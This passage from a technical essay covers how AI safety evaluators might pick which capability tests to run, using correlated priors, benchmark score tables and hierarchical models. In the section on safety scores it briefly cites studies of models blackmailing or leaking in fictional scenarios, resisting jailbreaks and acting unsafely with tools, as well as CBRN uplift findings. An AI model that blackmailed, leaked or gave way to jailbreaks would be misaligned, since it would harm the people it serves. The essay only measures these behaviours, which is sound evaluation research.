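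Selections can also fail on new kinds of test. Smola hid a group of related benchmarks while choosing from the others. On MTEB and MERGED, the selected benchmarks predicted the hidden group no better than random ones did. Counting the hidden benchmarks as targets helped on MTEB, even though the rule still couldn't select them. An evaluator who wants a few general tests to reveal something about biological risk should therefore include biological risk among the targets when choosing those tests.

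The number of questions in each test can also affect which tests to choose. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, about 140, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it chose by gain per question, compared with 0.373 when it ignored subject length and 0.707 for random choice. Choosing the shortest subjects worked nearly as well, and slightly better at some budgets. On MTEB, a similar adjustment made no significant difference.

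Decision value can be adjusted for cost in the same way. With three separate decisions, the cyber test has the higher value per unit of cost if it costs less than 1.38 times as much as the biology test.

Smola's study does not test the knowledge gradient. Each rule chooses all its benchmarks before anyone runs the new model, so no result can change the next choice. Choosing in advance doesn't make predictions worse when the correlations are known, but it can make decisions much worse. The study also weights every benchmark equally and does not measure decisions. It predicts scores rather than capabilities, so correlated errors make the predictions look better.

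### When the decision is not yet known

Houlsby and colleagues defend information criteria when the losses are unknown in advance or the results must serve several purposes. An evaluator who publishes results for developers, regulators and customers is in much the same position. Houlsby and colleagues add that expected losses can take a lot of computation.

Information can also justify a test that is useful only as a first step. When safeguards cost 90 units, for example, a single cyber test had no value under the knowledge gradient, but it would reduce the entropy of the yes-or-no question from 0.67 to 0.32 nats on average. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) makes this argument against the knowledge gradient and proposes valuing only information relevant to the decision. Without that restriction, the test would score just as highly even if the developer had already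 committed to the safeguards.

An evaluator who knows what kind of decision is coming but not the thresholds can also average the decision value over the possible thresholds. Suppose the threshold for a question is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, and the developer will know it when deciding. If the range starts at a and contains the estimate μ, the average benefit of the developer's choice is (μ − a)²/(2L). A test doesn't change the expected value of the estimate but adds σ̃² to its expected square, so the test is worth σ̃²/(2L) for that question.

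Summed variance reduction is therefore the right criterion for an evaluator who faces separate, equally weighted decisions and has no idea where the thresholds are. If each threshold could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the cyber test is worth 0.041 and the biology test about 0.042.

Even a rough idea of the thresholds can change the order of the tests. Suppose each threshold is normally distributed around the current estimate with standard deviation s. A test is then worth 0.399 × (√(σ̃² + s²) − s) for each question. With s = 1, the cyber test is worth 0.149 and the biology test 0.144. Cyber stays ahead until s reaches about 1.6, which is more than the evaluator's uncertainty about any of the capabilities. Above that, biology leads by so little that a small difference in cost would decide between them.

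## Estimating correlations from the scores of earlier models

To account for how one result informs several questions, an evaluator has to estimate the covariance matrix. The obvious source of data is a table of earlier models' test scores.

### From a table to a matrix

Smola gives a full recipe for benchmark scores, many of which are usually missing:

1. Standardize each test by subtracting its mean score and dividing by its standard deviation.
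2. If few scores are missing, estimate each correlation separately. Multiply each model's standardized scores on the two tests, and average over the models that took both.
3. If many are missing, use expectation maximization. Start with rough means and covariances, predict each model's missing scores from the scores it has, recompute the means and covariances, and repeat until they hardly change. Each round must also add the uncertainty of the predictions to the covariances, because predicted scores vary less than real ones.
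4. If there are fewer models than tests, shrink the matrix by mixing it with one that has no correlations. This pulls every estimated correlation towards zero.
5. Check that no weighted sum of tests has a negative variance. If one does, raise the negative eigenvalues (the variances of certain basic weighted sums) to a small positive number and rescale.

Correlations estimated separately for each pair of tests can form an invalid matrix, because each pair may involve different models. Suppose the estimates are 0.9 between tests A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. One weighted sum of the three scores then has a variance of −0.09, which is impossible. Raising that variance to just above zero changes the correlations to 0.84, 0.84 and 0.41. Shrinking every correlation by 10% instead gives 0.81, 0.81 and 0.36. Both repairs make the matrix valid, but they leave the evaluator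 almost certain about that weighted sum before running any test, so more shrinkage would be safer.

This estimate describes noisy scores, but the prior has to describe the capabilities they measure. If measurement errors are independent across tests, the evaluator can correct for them by subtracting each test's noise variance from the variance of its scores. For example, suppose two tests have standardized scores with a covariance of 0.64, and noise accounts for 0.2 of each variance. Each capability then has a variance of 0.8, so the correlation between them is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The subtraction can also make the covariance matrix invalid, so the evaluator should check the matrix afterward.

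### Too many pairs for too few models

A correlation matrix for 50 questions contains 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 distinct pairwise correlations. Suppose the evaluator has complete scores for 20 models, and all the true correlations are zero. About 5% of the estimates, or about 61, would be above 0.44 or below −0.44 by chance. The 20 models can differ from their average in at most 19 independent directions, so at least 31 independent weighted sums of the 50 scores would appear to have no variance.

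Real tables are often worse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and many pairs of benchmarks had only 5 to 12 models in common. Correlations from so few models can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between recognizing harmless behaviour by AI agents and not completing harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what you would expect if the two were unrelated.

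Another way to fill in the matrix is to use a kernel, a formula that gives the covariance of any two questions from a measure of how similar they are. In the mine example, the measure was the distance between two places in the tunnel. For benchmarks, *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* suggests using past scores, on the grounds that two benchmarks probably measure similar things if the same models do well and badly on both.

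A common kernel sets the correlation between two questions to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d² is the average squared difference between the models' standardized scores on the two questions, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls as d grows. If r is the raw correlation between the scores, d² equals 2(1 − r). With ℓ = 1, raw correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 become 0.82, 0.37 and 0.17.

This kernel always gives a valid matrix when the score table is complete. An evaluator can also add features such as the subject of the questions, which makes it possible to include a new test that no model has taken. But the kernel can't represent a negative correlation, and here it treats unrelated questions as related. It also doesn't make up for a lack of data. The mining company knew the distances in its tunnel exactly, whereas an evaluator has to estimate distances from the same few scores.

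*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tried kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel method, on the sparse BenchPress scores on which Smola's selection rules had failed. The regression's error was close to that of predicting each benchmark's average. A neural network trained on artificial tables had a lower error, 0.907 against 1.179, so sparse tables do contain some usable information.

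### The general factor

The matrix would be easier to estimate if a few common causes explained most of it. Principal component analysis is the usual way to check. The first component is the weighted sum of standardized scores that varies most across models, for weights of a fixed overall size. The second varies most among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Smola's tables, 2 components explain 90% of the variance for the 57 MMLU subjects, 6 for the 56 MTEB tasks and 8 for the 114 MERGED benchmarks.

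In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built a few capability measures from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and used them to predict certain other abilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to predict any benchmark from whatever scores a model already had. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them best with two components. Their final method had a median error of 4.6 points, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 for most benchmarks.

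They also looked at blocks of the table with no missing scores. Two components explained over 90% of the variance in each block, but the block with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models, so it could have at most five components.

All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on the first component, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret as general capability. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition mathematics and web search. CyberGym, the large test of finding software vulnerabilities, is among the benchmarks furthest towards the mathematics and search end. An evaluator who assumed that cyber skill goes with coding skill might therefore expect CyberGym scores to correlate most strongly with the wrong benchmarks. However, several benchmarks at that end are from 2026, so the component may partly separate old tests from new ones.

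Epoch AI goes further and uses a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the scores to estimate a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index predicts most benchmark scores well. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variance. The second, of borderline significance, mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The remaining components look like noise.

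The share of variance that one factor explains depends heavily on which tests are in the table. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% for 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Epoch AI's collection also includes tests involving video, computer use and a factory-building game.

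After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as evidence of specialization. The average is weak evidence, because removing the first component from five equally correlated tests would leave every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25, even without specialization. The differences between pairs are more interesting. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had one of −0.80. These numbers are rough, though, because they come from only 19 models.

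### Safety scores and dangerous capabilities

The general factor comes from tests of what models can do. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues warned that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can partly reflect progress in general capability. More recent results suggest that the connection between safety scores and capability depends on what a test measures.

Wang and colleagues gave each model a general score based on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This score correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, and it is unclear from the data whether this was a real change. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models act unsafely when they have tools, found a correlation of only about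 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability.

Some safety scores are correlated. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between refusing or failing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is not surprising, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. An evaluator could reasonably assume a positive correlation between two such tests, but should not give a test of behaviour the same correlations as a test of skill.

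Dangerous skills correlate more closely with general capability, although there is little public evidence for this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 technical report, compared models' general and biological capability with their ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It reports that Claude models were strong on both, and that reasoning models often did better on the protocols than standard models of similar capability.

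*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measured one model's uplift, meaning how much it improves what people can do, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model gave the most worrying help with radiological threats. For chemical threats it gave no detectable scientific uplift, but its help with improving practical plans came close to the threshold for concern. The paper concludes that general benchmarks alone can't predict such differences. Correlations across models can't be estimated from one model's results, but these results are evidence against using one general score for all four domains.

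### From many models to one new model

A table of scores may include both a weak model released years ago and a strong one released last month. The evaluator is uncertain about a single new model and already knows much about it, such as its release date, its developer and often its scores on general benchmarks. The relevant correlation is the one that remains after accounting for this information.

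In the risk example, cyber offence (Q1) and AI research (Q2) have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose each also has a correlation of c with a general score g. If the evaluator learns g exactly, the correlation between Q1 and Q2 becomes

(0.8 − c²) / (1 − c²)

and each variance falls from 1 to 1 − c².

| Correlation of each question with the general score | Correlation left between Q1 and Q2 | Variance left in each |
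|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.19 |

With c = 0.85 and the estimates still at their thresholds, the value of a cyber test for three separate decisions falls from 0.508 to 0.125. Spillover provides 22% of that value, down from 44%. The biology test is worth 0.368 if biology is unrelated to general ability, and 0.135 if biology depends on general ability as strongly as the first two questions do and has no other link to them. In both cases the evaluator should now start with biology. An evaluator who used the original correlation after looking at the general score would count the same evidence twice.

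Some of the shared variation comes from progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), but it warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to have higher correlations. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

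Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores on each of the five tests. Release date alone had explained 47% to 72% of the variance in those scores. Without the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Time explains some of the common factor but far from all of it. The rest could come from differences in computing power or budget, which an evaluator may also know in advance.

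Even a correlation that remains after these adjustments may not hold for the next model. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the general factor: one underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Past scores look much the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, a developer who trains heavily on coding and neglects biology will produce a model whose scores don't fit the earlier correlations. Epoch AI regards the unusual profile of the Claude models as slight evidence for the second explanation.

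Another problem is that expectation maximization assumes scores are missing at random, meaning that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value once the known scores are taken into account. Smola considers this unlikely, since a model's age, developer and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it. Developers can also choose which scores to publish. If two skills have a true correlation of 0.8, but developers publish a model's two scores only when their sum is above average, the correlation among the published scores would be 0.53. For uncorrelated skills, it would be −0.47.

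Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested predictions for 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores for the new model and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. In other trials, predictions were worse for models with no close match among the others and when the training data contained only old models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say their method can't reliably predict the scores of a model with an unusual profile, which is the kind of model that most needs a safety evaluation. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about relationships between benchmarks. They recommend checking predictions on unseen models and directly running the tests whose scores can't be predicted reliably.

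### The shortage of dangerous-capability scores

An evaluator can find general benchmark scores for dozens of models. Public results on dangerous capabilities are far fewer and harder to compare. Biology is one of the better-covered areas. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a public dashboard with over a dozen measures for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested in the same way. SecureBio also combines these measures into an index using Epoch AI's method. The scores could be used to estimate correlations within biology, but estimating correlations between biology and cyber offence would also require comparable cyber scores for the same models.

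Some existing tests are too easy to be useful for estimating correlations. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative about progress, although some harder ones still distinguish between models. If every recent model solves a task, its scores have no variance, so we can't use them to estimate its correlation with anything else.

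The tests also differ in how well they measure real risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test well above two other biology benchmarks because it asks about practical know-how that is hard to find in publications. Trials with people are more relevant still, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that developers don't run them in a standard way. Its comparison of model generations is missing results that nobody reported, and it lists the uplift for one 2026 model only as "modest".

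*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to learn how to forecast uplift from cheaper benchmarks, since a large trial can take months. It recommends different benchmarks for each domain, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and penetration-testing challenges for cyber risk. New trials would be run as spot checks or when a forecast exceeds a set threshold. This is a sensible use of correlation, but estimating the correlation first requires enough comparable trials.

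### Asking experts

Until then, an evaluator may have to ask experts for the missing correlations. Most people find it hard to state a correlation directly. It is easier to estimate the probability that, of two models, the one that is better at cyber offence is also better at AI research. If capabilities are normally distributed, a probability of p implies a correlation of sin(π(p − 0.5)).

| Expert's probability | Implied correlation |
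|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

If the evaluator already knows the new model's general score and release date, the question should specify that the two models have the same general score and similar release dates. Otherwise the experts' answers will reflect general progress, as a table of scores does. Experts can't be expected to answer 1,225 such questions, so it makes sense to ask about groups of related capabilities. Their answers can form an invalid matrix, so they need the same check as estimates from scores.

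An evaluator can combine earlier models' scores with expert opinion by deciding how many models' worth of data the opinion should count as. If 12 models give a correlation of 0.5, and experts whose opinion counts as 8 models estimate 0.8, the combined estimate is (12 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8)/20, or 0.62. Averaging two valid correlation matrices with these weights produces another valid correlation matrix.

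Little is known about how well experts judge correlations between AI capabilities. The evaluator can partly test this by also asking them about pairs of ordinary benchmarks that have plenty of scores, and then give less weight to experts who get those wrong. The test can reveal experts who think everything is related, but passing it doesn't prove that an expert is right about biological weapons.

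## Hierarchical and factor priors over many questions

Experts can't judge 1,225 correlations, but they can say which capabilities belong together and roughly how closely. A hierarchical prior needs little more than that. It models each capability as a combination of components, some of them shared with other capabilities, and the variances of the components determine the correlations.

### A prior with three levels

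Suppose each question belongs to one domain, such as software or biology. The capability on question i is

θᵢ = g + d + uᵢ

where g is a general component common to all questions, d is common to the questions in one domain, and uᵢ belongs to question i alone. The components are independent and have mean zero, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so each capability has a variance of 1. Two questions in the same domain share g and d, which gives them a covariance of 0.8. Two questions in different domains share only g, so their covariance is 0.5. Because the variances are 1, these are also the correlations.

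Under this prior, cyber offence and AI research are two questions in a software domain and keep their correlation of 0.8. Biology's correlation with both rises from 0 to 0.5, and its variance falls from 1.44 to 1. A score of +1 on a cyber test with a measurement noise of 1 changes the beliefs about cyber offence and AI research as before, but now also changes the belief about biology.

| Question | Change in estimate | Variance after the test |
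|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI research, same domain | +0.40 | 0.68 |
| Biology, different domain | +0.25 | 0.875 |

Half of the score's variance is measurement noise, so the evaluator attributes half of the surprise to error. She divides the other half among the components in proportion to their variances, with 0.25 going to the general component, 0.15 to the software domain and 0.10 to cyber offence itself. The AI research estimate rises by 0.40 because it shares the general and software components, and the biology estimate rises by 0.25 because it shares only the general one.

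The evaluator can estimate the three variances from a table of earlier scores by averaging the correlations within domains and, separately, those across domains. The average across domains is the general variance, the difference between the two averages is the domain variance, and the remainder is the variance specific to each question. With 50 questions in ten domains of five, two averages, over 100 and 1,125 pairs, replace 1,225 separate estimates. Chance errors in single pairs matter much less, although all the pairs still depend on the same few models. Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them would give variances of about 0.68, 0.11 and 0.21. Part of that 0.68 comes from progress over time, which an evaluator who knows a model's release date should remove.

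A prior built this way always gives a valid covariance matrix, because it adds up independent components with positive variances. However, it requires every pair within a domain to have the same correlation, and it doesn't allow negative correlations. The domains are also a guess about which skills go together, and that guess can be wrong. Grouping CyberGym with coding benchmarks, for example, might be a mistake.

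### Spreading tests across domains

The hierarchy affects where several tests should go. The table compares three ways to use five tests, each with a noise of 1, by the variance that remains for an untested question.

| Five tests of | Variance left, question in a tested domain | Variance left, question in an untested domain |
|---|---|---|
| One question, five times | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Five questions in one domain | 0.38 | 0.76 |
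| One question in each of five domains | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Testing five different questions in a domain is better than testing one question five times, because the question-specific parts partly average out. Neither plan reduces uncertainty much in other domains. Even perfect knowledge of one domain would leave a question in another domain with a variance of 0.69, the same variance achieved by testing one question in each of five domains.

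Now suppose there are 20 questions, five in each of four domains, and each question has its own safeguards and an estimate at its threshold. The first test is worth 3.30 by the formula for separate decisions. Of that, 0.28 comes from the question tested, 0.90 from the four others in its domain, and 2.12 from the 15 in other domains. Nearly two-thirds of the value therefore depends on the general variance of 0.5. If the evaluator already knows the general component from the model's ordinary benchmark scores, the same test is worth 0.55.

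The value of a test also depends on how the evaluator divides up the questions. If the 20 questions included ten about software and only two about biology, a first software test would be worth 3.72 and a first biology test 3.05, only because there are more software questions. That difference is right if each question has its own safeguards, but if all ten software questions inform one decision, the evaluator should value that decision once.

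### Letting the scores decide how much to pool

The three variances are fixed before testing starts, so the prior can't adapt if cyber offence turns out to be unlike the rest of its domain. *Hierarchical Knowledge Gradient for Sequential Sampling* (Mes, Powell and Frazier, 2011) presents a method that does adapt. It is designed to find the best of a large set of options, each described by several attributes, and to learn about many options from a single measurement. The user supplies an aggregation function that groups the options at each level. For risk questions, the levels could be the single question, its domain and the whole list.

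The method keeps an estimate at every level and updates all of them with each score. A cyber score changes the estimates for cyber offence, for software and for the whole list. The combined estimate for a question is a weighted average over the levels, with each level's weight proportional to

1 / (variance + bias²).

The variance is the uncertainty in that level's estimate. The bias is the error from using a group's average in place of the question's own value, and the method estimates it as the difference between the group's estimate and the question's own estimate. A broad group's estimate has a small variance, because many scores contribute to it, but often a large bias.

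For example, suppose the one cyber score so far is 1.0, the four software scores (including that one) average 0.4, and all ten scores average −0.2. The noise is again 1 per test.

| Level | Estimate | Variance | Bias² | Weight now | Weight after another cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Software | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All questions | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

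The combined estimate for cyber offence is 0.46. If the cyber score had been 0.4, matching the software average, the software level would have had no apparent bias and a weight of 0.56, and the question's own score would have had a weight of only 0.14. The method thus gives a group more weight when its average is closer to the question's own score. With a single score, though, the gap between them is mostly noise. Luck could easily put a question exactly like its neighbours 1 point above them, and it could make a very unusual question match them.

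Group averages also depend on which questions the evaluator has tested. After ten cyber tests and no AI research tests, the software average is a cyber average, and the method will use it to estimate AI research. The three-level prior avoids this because it treats the ten scores as evidence about one question.

To value a test, the evaluator has to predict both the new estimates and the new weights. Powell explains in *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* that the weights must be recomputed after every observation, and that the knowledge gradient accounts for this. The last column of the table gives the predicted weights, calculated from the current biases and the variances that will remain after the next test.

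This calculation treats the levels as independent sources, though they share scores. Unlike an exact Bayesian estimate, the combined estimate is therefore not a martingale, so its expected future value can differ from its present value. If the next cyber score is expected to equal the current estimate of 0.464, the expected new estimate is 0.475. The shift of 0.011 comes from reweighting the levels and carries no information. It is small, but one of the biology tests in the earlier example had a value of only 0.023. The usual calculation, which subtracts today's highest estimate, would count this drift as value. A downward drift could even make a test appear to have negative value.

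Mes and colleagues therefore change what they subtract. Let aᵢ be the expected new estimate for option i under the predicted weights, and bᵢ the amount by which that estimate moves with Z. The knowledge gradient is

KG(x) = E[maxᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ Z)] − maxᵢ aᵢ.

Both terms now include the drift, so their difference measures only the benefit of choosing after seeing the score and can't be negative. The algorithm that sorts straight lines computes the average as before.

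Mes and colleagues prove that the policy finds a best option given enough measurements, even if the groups are poor. As an option's own scores accumulate, the variance of the estimate based on them approaches zero, and any group with a real bias loses its weight. In their simulations, the policy performed about as well as the alternatives or significantly better. Computing time limits it to a few thousand options, far more than the number of risk questions anyone is likely to list. The simulations tested how well the policy picks one best option, so they don't show how well it would do with separate thresholds.

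An exact update is the better choice for a few dozen questions when the three variances are roughly known, because it takes little computation and does not drift. The method of Mes and colleagues is more attractive when the similarity of questions within a domain is unknown and there will be enough scores to estimate it.

### Factor and linear beliefs

A hierarchy allows each question only one domain. Factor beliefs are more flexible and describe every capability as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors:

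θ = Λz

Here z is the list of factors, and each row of Λ gives the weights, or loadings, for one question. A test in which an agent has to break into a laboratory's computers could load on both a software factor and a biology factor. Loadings can be negative, so factor beliefs can also represent skills that trade off against each other.

If the belief about z is normal with covariance matrix C, the belief about the capabilities is normal with covariance ΛCΛ′. The evaluator needs to update only the belief about the factors, using the formula for a test that measures a weighted sum. With 50 questions and three factors, the evaluator tracks 3 means and 6 variances and covariances instead of 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances. Multiplying the predictive shifts in the factors by Λ then gives the predictive shifts for all 50 questions.

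The loadings can come from a principal component analysis of earlier models' scores. They can also be known features of each question, such as whether it requires tool use or laboratory knowledge, with z as the unknown effect of each feature. Li and colleagues use this linear belief for problems with hundreds of possible features, few of which matter. Their method tracks the probability that each feature belongs in the model and updates it as results arrive. In controlled experiments it found the right features among hundreds of irrelevant ones and outperformed a knowledge gradient with ordinary linear beliefs. An evaluator who can run only ten or twenty tests should probably choose the features by hand.

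### What happens without the question-specific part

The equation θ = Λz leaves out anything specific to a single question. If principal components explain 90% of the variance in a table of scores, a factor belief without a question-specific part treats the remaining 10% as zero.

In the three-level prior, leaving out uᵢ reduces each variance from 1 to 0.8 and makes cyber offence and AI research perfectly correlated. Suppose the evaluator runs ten cyber tests with an average score of −0.5 and then considers AI research, which nobody has tested.

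| AI research after ten cyber tests | Factors only | With the question-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Chance of being over the threshold | 7% | 29% |
| Value of an AI research test for that decision | almost 0 | 0.027 |

The evaluator who uses only factors is far too confident, and would see no reason to run the AI research test that could correct the mistake. A check of average accuracy might not reveal this overconfidence, because the two estimates are close. More cyber tests make the overconfidence worse, because the variance under the factor belief approaches zero instead of 0.36.

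Restoring the missing question-specific part is easy if the evaluator tests each question at most once. The evaluator adds its variance to the measurement noise when updating the factors, and to the predicted variance when predicting an untested question. Repeated tests need more care because the specific part is the same every time and doesn't average out. Treating it as independent noise in each of the ten cyber tests would give AI research a variance of 0.30 instead of 0.42. The evaluator should track the specific part of any repeatedly tested question as an extra factor.

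### A hierarchical model that chooses the next task

Software-agent benchmarks provide a direct test of the question-specific part. In *HSPR*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate an agent's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its tasks. They took stored results from four versions of SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, and revealed them one at a time.

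Their model describes the new agent's ability with a few factors fitted to earlier agents' results. It also puts two tasks in the same group if each earlier agent either solved both or failed both. Each group has an uncertain success rate centred on the factors' prediction, so one success raises the estimate for the rest of the group without implying that the agent will solve every task in it.

The method usually picks the next task that is expected to most reduce the variance of the total score, S. For a task with outcome Y, the expected reduction is Cov(S, Y)² / Var(Y), which is the square of the predictive shift with a pass/fail outcome in place of a normally distributed score. Like the knowledge gradient, the rule looks one test ahead, but it is based only on the accuracy of a single total and ignores thresholds and decisions.

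The table gives the average error in percentage points with 10% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Full method | Without group uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 300 | 35 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Verified | 500 | 70 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Full | 2,294 | 14 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| Pro | 730 | 14 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Average | | | 1.66 | 1.81 |

Group uncertainty nearly halved the error on Full and made little difference elsewhere. The interval for the average improvement, −0.01 to 0.30, just includes zero. The choice of tasks mattered more. When Chen and colleagues kept the same estimation method but picked tasks at random, the average error was 3.09.

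On Full, the overconfident model also led the method to almost never test tasks that no earlier agent had solved. These made up 41% of the tasks, and new agents solved slightly under 2% of them. With group uncertainty, the method used 13% of its tests on these tasks, or about 30 of 229. Without it, the share was 0.19%, which is less than one test per agent. This difference may matter more than the average error to a safety evaluator, who has particular reason to look at tasks that no earlier model could do.

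The grouping rule probably helped on Full partly because there were so few earlier agents. With only 10 or 11 records to compare, many tasks looked identical, and groups averaged about eight tasks. On Verified, with over 50 records, almost every task was in its own group, so there was little to share. Agents in the earlier and new sets could also share the same underlying language model, which makes prediction easier than for a really new system.

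### Hierarchical models for analysing evaluations

Most hierarchical models of AI evaluations only analyse results that evaluators already have. The best-known example is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a general framework with accompanying software from the UK AI Security Institute. It was motivated by expensive tests of AI agents, which may produce fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and by reports that give a single average score without its uncertainty.

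Their models predict the number of correct answers from a success probability, expressed as log-odds so that effects can be added. The log-odds for a benchmark equal its domain's value plus a deviation, and the domain's value equals the model's overall value plus another deviation. Fitting all levels together produces partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards its group's average, and further when there are fewer results.

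One analysis estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains, with wide uncertainty. A second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and reaches much the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests. This is expected with hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, since pooling changes estimates little when data are plentiful.

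Another analysis covers several models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task and model. Most success rates were close to 0 or 1, so Luettgau and colleagues give each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. The same pattern gives evaluators a reason to prefer new tasks to repeated attempts, since an agent that has failed a task three times will usually fail it a fourth time.

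The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page describes a tool for analysing test results after they have been collected. It takes logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework, and is recommended for people who have already explored their data. In principle, its output could also be used in a knowledge-gradient calculation. Fitting such a model produces thousands of simulated sets of true capabilities, whose means and covariances are the μ and Σ that the calculation needs. The noise variance of a planned test with n tasks would be roughly 1/(np(1 − p)) in log-odds, where p is the expected success rate. For 20 tasks this is 0.2 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.05 at 95%, so a test that is too easy has about five times the noise variance.

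The priors would need to change first. In the comparison of two models, the overall log-odds have a prior variance of 1, while the deviations for models, domains and benchmarks have expected variances of only 0.01 each. Two benchmarks in different domains therefore have a prior correlation of about 0.98. This can be harmless when analysing thousands of answers, which can override the prior, but an evaluator choosing a first test would conclude that almost any benchmark reveals almost everything about performance on the others. Claude's results on coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, more than ten times the typical difference under such a prior.

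The same analysis gives each model its own domain and benchmark deviations, so one model's low score on a benchmark gives no reason to expect the next model to score lower on it than on other benchmarks. A crossed statistical model can represent shared benchmark difficulty because each result belongs to several overlapping groups. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to separate the effects of models, benchmarks and languages on accuracy. It estimates how much of the variation comes from a language itself and how much from its combination with a particular model or benchmark. An evaluator could use a similar decomposition of earlier models' results to estimate the general, domain and question-specific variances.

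Whether extra levels help depends on the data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied HiBayES to cyber evaluations in an international testing exercise, and a deeper hierarchy of domains, benchmarks and tasks fitted slightly worse than a simpler model. By contrast, for a trial with five tasks, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared a model that treated the tasks separately with one that pooled them, and chose the pooled model by cross-validation. Both models allowed for each participant's skill. Comparing how well models predict results they weren't fitted to is a sensible way to decide how many levels to use.

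Researchers also disagree about what domains share. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) links the subdomains within a domain through a common prior but assumes that the domains are independent. In the three-level prior, this would set the general variance to zero, so a cyber result would never change the biology estimate. That assumption is too strict for a model with no earlier scores, but it may be about right once the evaluator has accounted for the model's general ability.

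Some shared variation comes from the testing process. If one lenient grader marks every test, all the scores rise together, and a hierarchical model with no grader effect will attribute the rise to the general component and raise its estimates for untested questions. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework that assesses automated graders while also answering the main research question.

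## Adaptive testing of language models with correlated priors

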